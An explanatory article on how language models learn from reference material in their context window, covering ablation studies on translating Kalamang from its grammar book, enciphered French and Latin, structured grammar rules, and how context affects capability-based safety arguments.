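# How language models learn new skills from reference material in their context

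## What it means to learn from context

In-context learning is any improvement in a language model's performance on a task that comes from the text it receives during use, rather than from a change to the model itself. A model that cannot translate a rare language may translate some sentences once the user pastes in a grammar book. It may also be able to use unfamiliar software by following the manual. The ability is lost when the conversation ends, because the model itself has not changed.

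Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as learning a skill, and some of it clearly does not, such as copying an answer from the context. The question matters in practice because AI developers have defended releasing their models by arguing that the models cannot do certain dangerous things, and what a model can do may depend on what is in its context.

### Weights, tokens and the context window

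A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting one token and adding it to the text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts little by little over a vast body of text. Reading a document does not change the weights. Changing them takes more training, such as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on one kind of task.

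The context window is the text a model can read when it answers: instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the answer written so far. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data.

A document in the context can improve a language model's answers even though the model's weights, w, stay the same. Without the document, the model computes P(answer | question; w), the probability of each possible answer given the question. With it, the model computes P(answer | document, question; w). Only the input differs, which explains why the output can change but not why the new output should be better.

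Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, suggest that models acquire the ability to learn from context during training. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task several times in a row, such as a series of sums or corrected spellings, and a model has to use the earlier cases to predict the later ones well. The paper describes training as a slow outer loop that sets the model's weights. It uses the term "in-context learning" for an inner loop that runs within a single stretch of text and doesn't change the weights.

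### From a few examples to whole books

Before 2020, researchers usually got good results from a language model on a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of solved examples or more. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI instead left the 175 billion weights of their model GPT-3 unchanged and put the task into the prompt, which saves the computation that fine-tuning needs (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). They tried an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one solved example (one-shot), and as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Across 42 benchmarks, larger models did better in every setting, and few-shot scores rose fastest with size.

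A small experiment in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" comes close to learning from reference material. GPT-3 was given the definition of a made-up word, such as "Gigamuru", a Japanese musical instrument, and asked to use it in a sentence. It wrote about getting one as a gift from an uncle and loving to play it at home. For "screeg", to swing a sword at something, it made up the past tense "screeghed". The experiment covered only five such words, all in one sitting, so it illustrates the ability more than it measures it.

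GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, which is too small for a manual. Google's *Long context* lists the sizes that followed as 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard window of 128,000 tokens and a window of a million for a limited group of testers. Willison (2024), writing that day, also mentions research results at ten million. A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or seven or eight novels, so a whole grammar book now fitted. Google's *What is a long context window?* gives the example of the only grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers.

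By November 2026, context windows of a million tokens were common. Anthropic gives developers that much on all its recent models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 tokens on the rest. The limit also depends on the product. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a million tokens through the developer interface but 500,000 in the chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which also equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports a million tokens for Google's model, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports the same for Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model.

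A model that can fit a book in its context window may not use the book well. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot".

### Four ways a document can raise a score

Suppose someone invents a language and writes a single page about it. The page has a word list with *veshu* (stone), *tralo* (river), *pimsa* (bird) and *gorn* (lamp). It also has two example plurals, *veshuk* (stones) and *tralok* (rivers), and a rule that nouns ending in a vowel form their plural by adding *-k* to the end, while nouns ending in a consonant add *o-* to the front.

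A model with this page in its context window can translate "bird" by looking the word up. For "birds", it can follow the two examples. Both add *-k*, so a model that continues the pattern correctly writes *pimsak*, whether or not it used the rule. The word for "lamps" is *ogorn*, and no word in the list or the examples is formed this way. A model that keeps copying the examples will write *gornk*. To get *ogorn*, it has to find the rule, recognize that *gorn* ends in a consonant, and apply the half of the rule that no example illustrates.

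The remaining source is recall of what training already stored in the weights. Recall doesn't help in the example above as long as the language really is new. But if the inventor had formed plurals with *-s*, a model would get most of them right without the page, because English and Spanish do the same. The overlap is harder to see with real languages and procedures, and nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data to check for it.

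A model learns from examples when it continues a pattern from solved cases, and from explanations when it applies a stated rule, description or procedure to a new case. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) calls the second kind "explicit learning", a term borrowed from research on second-language acquisition. The two kinds can overlap. Given fifty examples with both kinds of noun, a model might work out the *o-* for itself, and it would then have something very like a rule that nobody had stated. If the page had listed *ogorn* as the plural of *gorn*, the model could have looked up the answer to the hardest question.

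The differences among the four matter because some work on a wider range of cases than others. Looking up helps only where the document contains the answer, and continuing a pattern helps where the new case resembles the old ones. A model that can apply a stated procedure can also handle cases the manual doesn't mention, which is most of what people mean when they say someone has learned a skill from a book.

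### Measuring the gain

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

gain = score with the document − score without the document

Comparing a model's scores with and without a document accounts for what the model could do unaided, but it does not rule out recall, because the document can also make recall easier. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one solved example and 71.2% with many. The examples were other trivia questions with their answers, which do not reveal the answer to the next question. The 6.9-point gain did come from context, but the examples almost certainly helped the model recall knowledge already in its weights. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether few-shot learning teaches a model a task from scratch or helps it recognise one from training. They suspected that the answer varies by task, since using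 invented words probably involves new learning, whereas the skill of translating into French must come from training.

The size of the gain also doesn't show which of the other three sources produced it. For example, two models might be tested on ten nouns of the invented language that the examples do not cover, six ending in vowels and four in consonants. Both score zero without the page. With it, the first model copies the pattern and gets all six vowel nouns right and all four consonant nouns wrong. The second applies the rule but sometimes makes mistakes, and gets four vowel nouns and two consonant nouns right. Both gain 60 percentage points, but only the second has shown any learning from explanations.

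To find out where a gain came from, an experimenter has to vary what goes into the window. A test that removes one part of the material to see how much the score depends on it is an ablation. For the invented language the conditions would look like this:

| What the model receives with the question | What can earn points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | recall |
| Word list | recall, looking up |
| Word list and examples | recall, looking up, continuing a pattern |
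| Word list and rule, without examples | recall, looking up, applying a rule |
| The whole page | all four |

The difference between the second and fourth rows shows how much the rule helps on its own. The difference between the third and fifth shows how much it helps a model that already has the examples, which can be much less. If every noun in the test ended in a vowel, the rule alone and the examples alone could each produce a perfect score, and combining them would not improve it. An experimenter who ran only the examples-only condition would wrongly conclude that the model cannot use rules.

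Marmonier and colleagues compared conditions of this kind. Every prompt contained dictionary entries. Some prompts had nothing more, some added excerpts from a grammar book, and some added only the translated examples from those excerpts. The excerpts kept their examples, partly because real grammar books have them and partly because removing them might confuse a model. Any improvement from the excerpts over the examples alone therefore came from the explanations. The researchers also chose test words based on where each appeared: in a translated example, where a model can copy the form; only in an explanation, which points to a rule without showing the result; or nowhere in the grammar, so that the model has to infer which rule applies.

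None of these conditions rules out recall, so the content itself also has to be new. Brown and colleagues could search their own training data for overlaps with the tests. The search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension sets. In every case the team examined, the passage was in the training text, but the questions and answers were not. Outside researchers cannot run such a search on a commercial model, so they invent test material. Marmonier and colleagues enciphered French and Latin to make languages that no model had been trained on. For CL-bench, a test of learning from documents, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write fictional material, alter real material or pick very obscure or recent material. As a check, they ran a model without the documents, and it solved under 1% of the tasks.

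Studies in this field report results using three main kinds of score, and a ten-point gain means something different in each. One is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. It gives no credit for answers that are close but not identical, so it suits single words and short phrases but is strict for long sentences.

Translation studies more often use chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards overlapping sequences of characters. Let P be the share of the character sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the model's translation, each averaged over sequences of one to six characters. The usual form is

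chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives R more weight than P. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words. Partial credit makes the score sensitive to small improvements, but it also rewards answers that miss the point of the test. The wrong plural *gornk* shares so many sequences with the right one, *ogorn*, that it scores about 54, and a model that copies *gorn* straight from the word list, with no plural at all, does better still. Exact match gives both zero. In a chrF result, then, a good part of the gain may come from looking up words.

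Longer tasks can be scored by solve rate, the share of tasks in which the answer meets every requirement. This is the strictest of the three measures. Tasks in CL-bench average about 17 requirements each. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 42% of tasks with 17 requirements, so a model can have a low solve rate even if it picked up most of what the document contained.

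### Inability arguments

An inability argument is a safety argument that a model is safe to deploy because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate it with a robber who cannot steal a diamond because he is an infant. To make the argument, a team that plays the attacker first lists the ways people could use the model to cause a catastrophe, or the model could cause one itself. The team then devises harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous plans either. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and argues that it will keep failing them while it is in use. The argument also requires the team to have been about as inventive as real users would be. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes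 these as the arguments developers had mainly relied on until then. The claim can be very broad, as in the example that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives of a system "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

A user can paste a manual into a model's context window without modifying the model. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one proxy task, a set of questions about developing biological weapons, with 50% correct as the mark to watch. If testers ask such questions with nothing else in the window, they don't measure how much a user could raise the score by adding relevant papers or protocols. Similarly, a model that scores zero on the invented plurals without the page may score 60% with it, so the zero is not evidence that the model cannot form them. Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes up part of this difference,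 because it puts into the weights some of what a document would put into the window. But Clymer and colleagues note that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability, for example when the demonstrations are too few or too alike, or when the model could do the task by a method they do not show. A document can help in that last case by describing the missing method.

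## Translating a real language from its grammar book

Describing a real language takes hundreds of pages, rather than the single page needed for the invented language with *pimsak* and *ogorn*. The best-known test of whether a model can learn from that much text uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with very few speakers. Kalamang barely appears on the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned much of it in training. But the linguist Eline Visser has described it thoroughly, in a dictionary with over 3,000 entries published in 2020 and a 500-page grammar published in 2022. In 2023, Visser, Garrett Tanzer and three colleagues turned this material into a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB).

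### What the model receives

A model taking the test translates between English and Kalamang, in both directions, with the grammar, a bilingual word list and some translated sentences in its context window. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compact ways of storing long documents, describes these materials. The grammar comes as plain text, either whole or in one of two shortened versions. The shorter one, at about 50,000 tokens, has an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning (such as the *-s* in "stones"). The other, at about 100,000 tokens, has the chapters that MTOB's designers thought most important for translation. The designers also supply roughly 400 sentence pairs, then test the model on 50 other sentences in each direction and score it with chrF.

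Visser wrote the grammar for linguists, not for people who want to speak Kalamang. It alternates between prose about how the language works and example sentences in interlinear gloss, which has three lines: the Kalamang sentence cut into its parts, a label under each part, and an English translation. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024), a careful study of the benchmark, includes one such example about a dog eating a fish. The label "fish=OBJ" under *sor=at* shows that *sor* means fish and that the ending *-at* marks the thing that gets eaten.

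A good translation could therefore come from looking words up, copying the example sentences or applying the prose, in any mixture.

### Google's comparison with a human learner

MTOB became widely known through the launch of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes the central claim of Google's technical report, that Gemini learns to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content." That person did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same book.

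Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) read the result less favourably. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, they summarise both the original MTOB paper and the Gemini report as finding that models do far better than nothing but fail to match the human. The two accounts may be compatible, because Google's sentence covers only translation into Kalamang, and Petty and colleagues do not separate the two directions of translation.

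The comparison also has weaknesses. Aycock and colleagues point out that 50 short, easy sentences are not much to generalise from, and that the human could have kept learning from the test sentences while working through them. The Gemini report's description of the two as being at "a similar level" relies on ratings by this same non-fluent person, who also rated their own translations. This could bias the ratings in either direction, since people may be kind to their own work, and a rater who knows the language only from the book will miss any mistake that the book doesn't equip them to notice.

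Automatic scores avoid a human rater's bias, but Petty and colleagues warn that overlap scores such as chrF can make translations look better than they are. Checking the scores against native speakers' judgments is difficult and expensive when a language has so few speakers.

Even if the human and the model translated equally well, we could not tell from the result which part of the book the model had used.

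### Taking the book apart

Aycock and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, split the grammar into two parts: the parallel examples and the book's bilingual word and phrase pairs (about 18,000 tokens), and the explanations (about 81,000). They counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so a language model's own count would be higher. They merged MTOB's two test sets into one of 100 sentences and scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations with chrF++. They used Flash because the larger Pro would have cost too much to run.

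| What Gemini 1.5 Flash receives | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the examples. Adding them to the explanations raises the score by 11.8 points for translation into Kalamang and 6.9 for translation into English. Adding the explanations to the examples makes the text more than five times as long, but raises the score by 3.6 points into Kalamang and lowers it by 0.3 into English.

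The 3.6-point gap shrinks further when the examples are easier to read. When the researchers reformatted them as clean triples of Kalamang, gloss and English, the examples alone scored 33.7 into Kalamang, 0.7 points below the whole book. The researchers also tried shorter prompts, averaging about 800 tokens, by retrieving the five most similar example sentences from the book for each word in the sentence to be translated. These prompts scored 38.9 into Kalamang, 4.5 points above the whole book, and 33.4 into English, about a point below it.

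Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with eight billion weights, gained even less from the explanations. It scored 2.7 when translating into Kalamang with no reference material, 3.3 with the explanations, and 20.3 with the glossed examples.

### Words or rules

The whole book still has a small lead into Kalamang, and the explanations on their own beat an empty window by a wide margin. Aycock and colleagues think that vocabulary accounts for the lead. For each prompt, they worked out what share of the distinct words in the test sentences appears anywhere in the prompt. Then, for each direction, they fitted a straight line:

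score = a + b × share of test words covered

The relationship is statistically significant in both translation directions (p < 0.005), and every prompt tested, including the whole book, falls within the line's 95% confidence band. On this account, the whole book scores higher because it contains more of the words needed for the test.

The regression is good evidence that vocabulary matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the rules do nothing, because a prompt could gain a point or two from them and still fall inside the band. One comparison in the study is consistent with the rules helping. With the full word list added to both prompts, the whole book scored 39.6 into English, against 34.7 for the plain sentence pairs taken from it, even though the word list should have evened out much of the difference in vocabulary. The gap into English disappeared when the researchers added MTOB's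 400 extra sentence pairs to both prompts. The prompt without the book's prose then scored 46.6 into English, against 46.1 with the prose, though it still trailed into Kalamang, 40.7 to 43.7. Explanations seem to add little, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they add nothing.

Vocabulary is probably also why the explanations alone double the score obtained with an empty context window. An author can't explain the ending *-at* without citing it, usually on a noun and with a translation. Removing the example sentences leaves these citations in place. The coverage figures also support this, because if the whole book covers more of the test words than the examples do, the additional words must come from the explanations.

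Another of the study's prompts supports this. Aycock and colleagues wrote a description of Kalamang's grammar, containing no Kalamang text, from Grambank, a database in which linguists record the features of languages in a standard form (whether the verb comes last, for example, or whether nouns take case endings). Gemini scored 10.8 when translating into Kalamang with this prompt and 11.0 with nothing, so the grammatical information did not help without words to apply it to. A word list helped considerably even without grammar. It beat the explanations by 6.5 points into Kalamang, and replacing each word with its nearest dictionary match, without a language model, scored 18.9.

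Part of this comes from chrF++ giving partial credit for the right nouns with the wrong endings. Isolating the effect of the rules would require a different comparison, such as a word list with and without explanations, scored only on words whose form a rule changes. Marmonier and colleagues could choose test words in roughly this way because they had made their own languages.

The researchers also fine-tuned NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion weights that covers some 200 languages but not Kalamang, on the roughly 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. This took an hour on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, 0.2 below Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, about six points below Gemini. The fine-tuning included none of the book's explanations, so the sentence pairs alone contain enough to nearly match Gemini's score into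 Kalamang. This doesn't show how Gemini reached its score, but a test that a model can do equally well on without reading the explanations is a poor measure of learning from them. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026), a paper about training the contents of documents into a model's weights, similarly describes MTOB as testing memorisation more than reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

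### Other languages

Kalamang could be a special case, so Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani. Each language has a standard test set of about 1,000 sentences. Gemini had already learned some of both languages in training, so recall contributes more to its scores than it does for Kalamang.

The reference material made little difference to Gemini's translations into Nepali, which scored between 41.8 and 42.6 whether the prompt contained no material, the examples, the explanations or the whole book. For translation into Guarani, the material lowered the score from 26.6 to 25.8 with the examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations. A loss of seven points is hard to explain if the model merely ignored the text. In discussing Kalamang, the researchers suggest that a long prompt makes it harder for a model to find the relevant passages, an effect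 Anthropic calls context rot. The extra text may also have interfered with Gemini's existing knowledge of Guarani.

Grammar books did somewhat better in a larger survey. *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, including Kalamang. It compared four prompts: the translation request alone, the request with dictionary entries, the request with dictionary entries and a few example sentences similar to the one to be translated, and all of these plus a full grammar book of roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. For translation from English, the prompt with dictionary entries and examples but no grammar book did best in 12 of the 16 languages, and the prompt with the grammar book did best in three. For translation into English, the prompt with the grammar book did best in six languages. The request alone also did best in six, mostly languages that GPT-4 probably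 knew already.

In Hus and Anastasopoulos's tests, adding the grammar lowered the score for translation into Kalamang from 41.9 to 37.3 but raised the score for translation from Kalamang into English from 27.6 to 34.8. The gain into English was bigger for Natugu, another language with very little text online, where the score rose from 9.9 to 23.7. These are the best results for whole grammar books in any of the comparisons here, but the study did not test the books' prose and examples separately. Each grammar added its own translated examples to the few already in the prompt. Those examples may well account for most of the 7.2-point gain for Kalamang, since Aycock and colleagues found that the examples in the Kalamang grammar helped far more than its prose when they separated the two.

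Hus and Anastasopoulos also tried to predict when a grammar helps. Their regression predicts the full prompt's scores from the model's score without help, the dictionary's size, the amount of parallel text available for the language, and the grammar's length and readability. They conclude that grammars suit languages with fewer than about a thousand parallel sentences. This is plausible, since a model that has seen little of a language has the most to gain. But the estimate is rough, because the regression has five predictors for only sixteen languages and many of the grammars were scans with page headers and broken tables left in.

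The results for Manchu were more negative. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 study by several of them in which adding grammatical information to the prompt did not improve translation from Manchu. They also tried chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, hoping this would help it apply the grammar, but the translations got worse. The dictionary did help, according to Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), who also summarise the study in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*.

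### Tasks that ask about the grammar itself

Translation may be an unfair test of a grammar book. A translator who knows most of the words can often guess how they fit together, and correct word endings raise the chrF++ score only slightly. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks where grammar should matter more.

In one task, Gemini saw a real Kalamang sentence next to a damaged copy and had to pick the real one. The damage ranged from swapping two neighbouring words to shuffling the whole sentence. Guessing would be right half the time, and Gemini was right at least 99% of the time on the same task in English. In the other task, Gemini saw a Kalamang sentence already split into morphemes and had to write the line of labels under it. Its score was the share of morphemes it labelled correctly.

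The book's explanations did poorly here too. On the labelling task, Gemini got 21.0% of the morphemes right with the explanations, 45.4% with the examples and 40.1% with the whole book, so adding the explanations to the examples lowered its score. On the other task, the examples matched or beat the whole book at every level of damage, and beat the explanations by up to 18 points on the shuffled sentences.

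The description from Grambank, which had been worthless on its own for translation, did help here. Given both the description and the examples, the model scored 46.1% on the labelling task, the best result of any system tested, including several that the researchers had trained for that task. The combination also gave the best overall results at picking the real sentence, beating the examples alone by up to three points. Aycock and colleagues conclude that a model can use grammatical information if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it.

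The margins are small, though. The labelling test had 97 sentences with 447 words, so a lead of 0.7 points amounts to a few labels. The contrast between the two forms of grammar is more convincing. The book's prose and the Grambank entries describe the same language, but linguists had already reduced the entries to definite statements about word order, tense and case. A model given the book has to find the relevant passage among 81,000 tokens and work out what it implies for the sentence at hand.

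### Training a model to use the material

These experiments used general-purpose models that had not been trained to work from a grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues asked whether such training would help, and in particular whether it would carry over to languages not included in it.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries per word, three or five similar sentence pairs and, where a grammar existed, two passages from it. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a translation. Its reward, r, was the chrF score of that translation, and nobody graded the reasoning. For every prompt the model wrote several answers, and the training compared each with the rest of its group:

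A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The training languages were four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other little-documented languages. For comparison, the team also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training models on the same prompts to reproduce the correct translation.

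The main test was translation from English into five languages outside the training set, Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The paper reports chrF scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 0.18 before any training, 0.27 after reinforcement learning and 0.09 after supervised fine-tuning. On the Romansh varieties used in training, fine-tuning scored higher than reinforcement learning, 0.60 to 0.52. The fine-tuned model had learned Romansh but had become worse, on average, at using a dictionary to translate into other languages. It still beat the untrained model on Kalamang, 0.29 to 0.26, but scored 0.01 on Kachin. A second small model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern.

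Without the reference material, the average score of the model trained by reinforcement dropped from 0.27 to 0.12, so it had got better at using the material in its context rather than memorising something generally useful about small languages. In one example from the Kalamang test, this time into English, the reference translation says that Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold. The model trained by reinforcement wrote that Rustam wants to wash and feels cold, while the fine-tuned model wrote that Rustam wants to wash his hands.

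To see which material mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues trained more copies of Qwen3-4B, each with one component left out of both training and testing. The score for translation into Kalamang was 0.346 with the full prompt, 0.263 without the dictionary, 0.273 without the sentence pairs, and 0.332 without the grammar. Removing the grammar lowered the score for translation into English by only 0.002. Even a model trained for the task got almost all of its benefit from the dictionary and sentence pairs.

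However, this is a fairly weak test of grammar. Each prompt had two passages, chosen by the letters they share with the sentence to be translated. This method finds passages that mention similar words, but they may not state the rule the sentence depends on. Each condition also had only one training run, so a difference of 0.014 could be chance.

Some of the gain from training may come from writing translations that chrF happens to favour, because chrF was both the reward and the test, and the team did no human evaluation. "Unseen" also means only that the language was absent from this extra training. Wolof and Guarani both have some presence online, so the model may have seen them earlier. Even so, the rise from 0.18 to 0.27 on languages left out of the training suggests that developers can train models to use reference material better. A model that does badly with a manual may do better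 with the same manual after modest training on other manuals.

### Rules arranged into steps

Pei and colleagues suspected that models fail with grammar because nobody shows them which rule to apply and when. They worked on translation into English from Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in northwest China and nearly identical to Manchu in its written form, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 people in Nepal.

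Both languages have treebanks, collections of sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech, its grammatical features, and the word it depends on. The team wrote short rules, 77 for Xibe and 82 for Chintang, and tied each to a mark in the treebank. A program could then work through a sentence from its smallest phrases upwards. At each step it stated what the words are, inserted the rules that apply, described how the words combine, and left a blank for the phrase's meaning. The model had to fill in the blanks in order until it had translated the whole sentence.

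The researchers compared this guide with two simpler prompts. One had only the dictionary entries for the words in the sentence. The other added the relevant rules as a plain list. These are some of the chrF scores, from 0 to 100:

| Model and language | Dictionary | With list of rules | With rules in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Chintang | 28.8 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Xibe | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.4 |
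| Qwen3 8B, Chintang | 17.5 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Xibe | 26.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Chintang | 23.1 | 17.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Xibe | 27.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 |

The list of rules helped the largest model a little in both languages but lowered one smaller model's score by up to 11 points. The steps did better than the list in every row, and better than the dictionary alone in all but the last. The gains are larger when translations are scored on meaning instead of shared characters. Another language model rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation kept, out of 100. For Gemma 4 31B on Chintang, the ratings rose from 37.5 with the dictionary to 43.2 with the list and 65.1 with the steps.

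This is the strongest evidence from a real language that rules in the context can improve translation, and the prompts contained no parallel sentences from which the model could have copied. But the steps contain more linguistic information than the list, although Pei and colleagues describe the two as equivalent in this respect. The steps also state each word's grammatical role and which words belong together, an analysis that comes from the linguists who annotated the sentence. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out an analysis someone else has prepared, but not how much of the improvement comes from the rules and how much from being told the structure of the sentence.

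Models were bad at preparing the analysis themselves. The team trained several of them to write the steps, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. Qwen3 8B's score on Chintang rose from 20.8 to 25.1 after fine-tuning and to 25.5 after reinforcement learning, well short of the 31.2 it reached when the steps were supplied. The models quickly learned the format, but the steps they wrote contained many mistakes. For example, one Xibe sentence is about shutting one's ears while stealing a bell. The trained model chose "press" where the dictionary also offered "close", attached the ears to the wrong verb, and produced "He is robbing small bells at the ear."

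Errors like these go together with worse final translations. When Gemma 4 31B had the steps, the judge gave its Xibe translations an average of 74 if it filled in every blank correctly and 54 if it got at least one wrong. Some of this gap must come from the difficulty of the sentences, since harder ones lead to both more wrong blanks and worse translations.

Reinforcement learning helped much more in Šnajdr and colleagues' study than in Pei and colleagues', but the two studies used it for different tasks. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a model to make better use of dictionary entries and examples, and any reasoning that led to a good translation was acceptable. Pei and colleagues trained a model to produce a correct grammatical analysis of a language it barely knew, with at most eight attempts per sentence to learn from. They say that their setup may have been too small.

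### Newer models

The experiments that test parts of the Kalamang materials separately used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2024 or earlier, and small open models. A better model might benefit more from the prose explanations. When translating into Kalamang, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.6 points from the explanations and Gemini gained 11.6, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model.

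The most recent Kalamang scores from a major developer are for Llama 4, from 2025. On Meta's *Llama 4* page, both versions of the model scored slightly lower on translation into Kalamang with the whole book than with half of it. The larger version, Maverick, scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with the whole, and the smaller version, Scout, scored 42.2 and 39.7. On translation into English, Maverick scored 46.4 with half the book and 46.7 with the whole, and Scout scored about 36 with either. MTOB uses chrF, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the chrF++ scores of Aycock and colleagues.

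Meta lists no score without the book. That omission matters more for newer models than it did for the first ones, because Visser's grammar and its source files are free to download and the benchmark has been public since 2023. A model trained since then may have had both in its training data, so some of its score could be recall.

A search found no Kalamang scores for any of the leading models of 2026, so the comparison between a grammar's explanations and its examples does not appear to have been repeated on a current model. The finding that models get little from the explanations therefore comes from tests on models that are either small or at least two years old.

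## Invented languages and formal grammars

Even with a language as small as Kalamang, researchers can't be sure what a model knew beforehand. Small languages borrow words from larger neighbours and often share ancestors with them, as Marmonier and colleagues point out, so a model may recognise parts of a language it has never read. Inventing a language avoids this problem and lets researchers decide which rules each test sentence needs. They can also give each sentence a single correct translation, which allows them to score translations by exact match.

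### French and Latin in cipher

Marmonier and colleagues wanted a made-up language with the irregularities of a real one, so they enciphered French and Latin. Modern encryption turns *maison* (house) and *maisons* (houses) into unrelated strings, which destroys the plural rule being tested. A cipher that swaps each letter for another preserves the rule, but language models can often read the result. The team instead replaced some letters with single letters and others with pairs. In one version, *a* becomes *du*, *v* becomes *sé*, *e* becomes *mé* and *u* becomes *p*, so French *aveu* (confession) turns into *dusémép*. For half of the French items, the team also reversed the letters of the whole sentence, which turns suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match.

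The grammar text came from Wikipedia's articles on French and Latin grammar, with the explanations in English and the French or Latin words in cipher. The test covers 14 grammatical phenomena, ten from French and four from Latin, with 100 phrases or short sentences for each. Each of the 1,400 items has its own cipher key, so deciphering one doesn't help with the next.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It received each item with each of the three prompt types described earlier: dictionary entries alone, entries with the grammar's translated examples, and entries with the relevant grammar excerpts.

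### One plural, step by step

A sample prompt asks for "the confessions" in a language named Biruméolébu, which is the word "French" in the same cipher. The dictionary entry gives *dusémép*, a masculine noun. The grammar excerpts explain articles, gender and half a dozen ways of forming a plural. A correct answer takes four steps:

1. Nouns normally add *-v* in the plural, as in *zudurèvkov* (houses), but those ending in *-dup* or *-mép* add *-ri*. *Dusémép* ends in *-mép*.
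2. Four nouns with these endings are exceptions and add *-v* after all. *Dusémép* is not among them, so the plural is *dusémépri*.
3. The article "the" is *nmév* before any plural noun, whatever its gender.
4. The article comes before the noun, which gives *nmév dusémépri*. (In French this is *les aveux*.)

The translated examples include two nouns in *-mép* with different plurals, *fmépri* (games) and *xomépv* (tires), but only the grammar text identifies which is the exception. Continuing a pattern and applying a rule lead to different answers here, as with *gornk* and *ogorn* in the invented language described earlier.

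### When several rules apply at once

GPT-4o-mini scored 0% when translating into the invented languages with only the dictionary, even when it reasoned in writing first. It averaged 1.8% with the examples and 9.5% with the grammar text. A model that had recognized the French behind the cipher could have formed plurals from memory and scored above zero with the dictionary alone, so recall seems to have played no part.

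The individual scores vary widely around the average. The table shows some of them as percentages, all with chain of thought. The last column is for a version the team fine-tuned.

| What the item requires | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar | Grammar, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural noun, masculine adjective | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural noun, feminine adjective | 0 | 3 | 91 |
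| Verb form | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb form, plural noun | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Verb form, plural noun, masculine adjective | 0 | 2 | 86 |
| Plural noun, agreement of the past participle | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin type: verb, subject and object | 1 | 3 | 3 |
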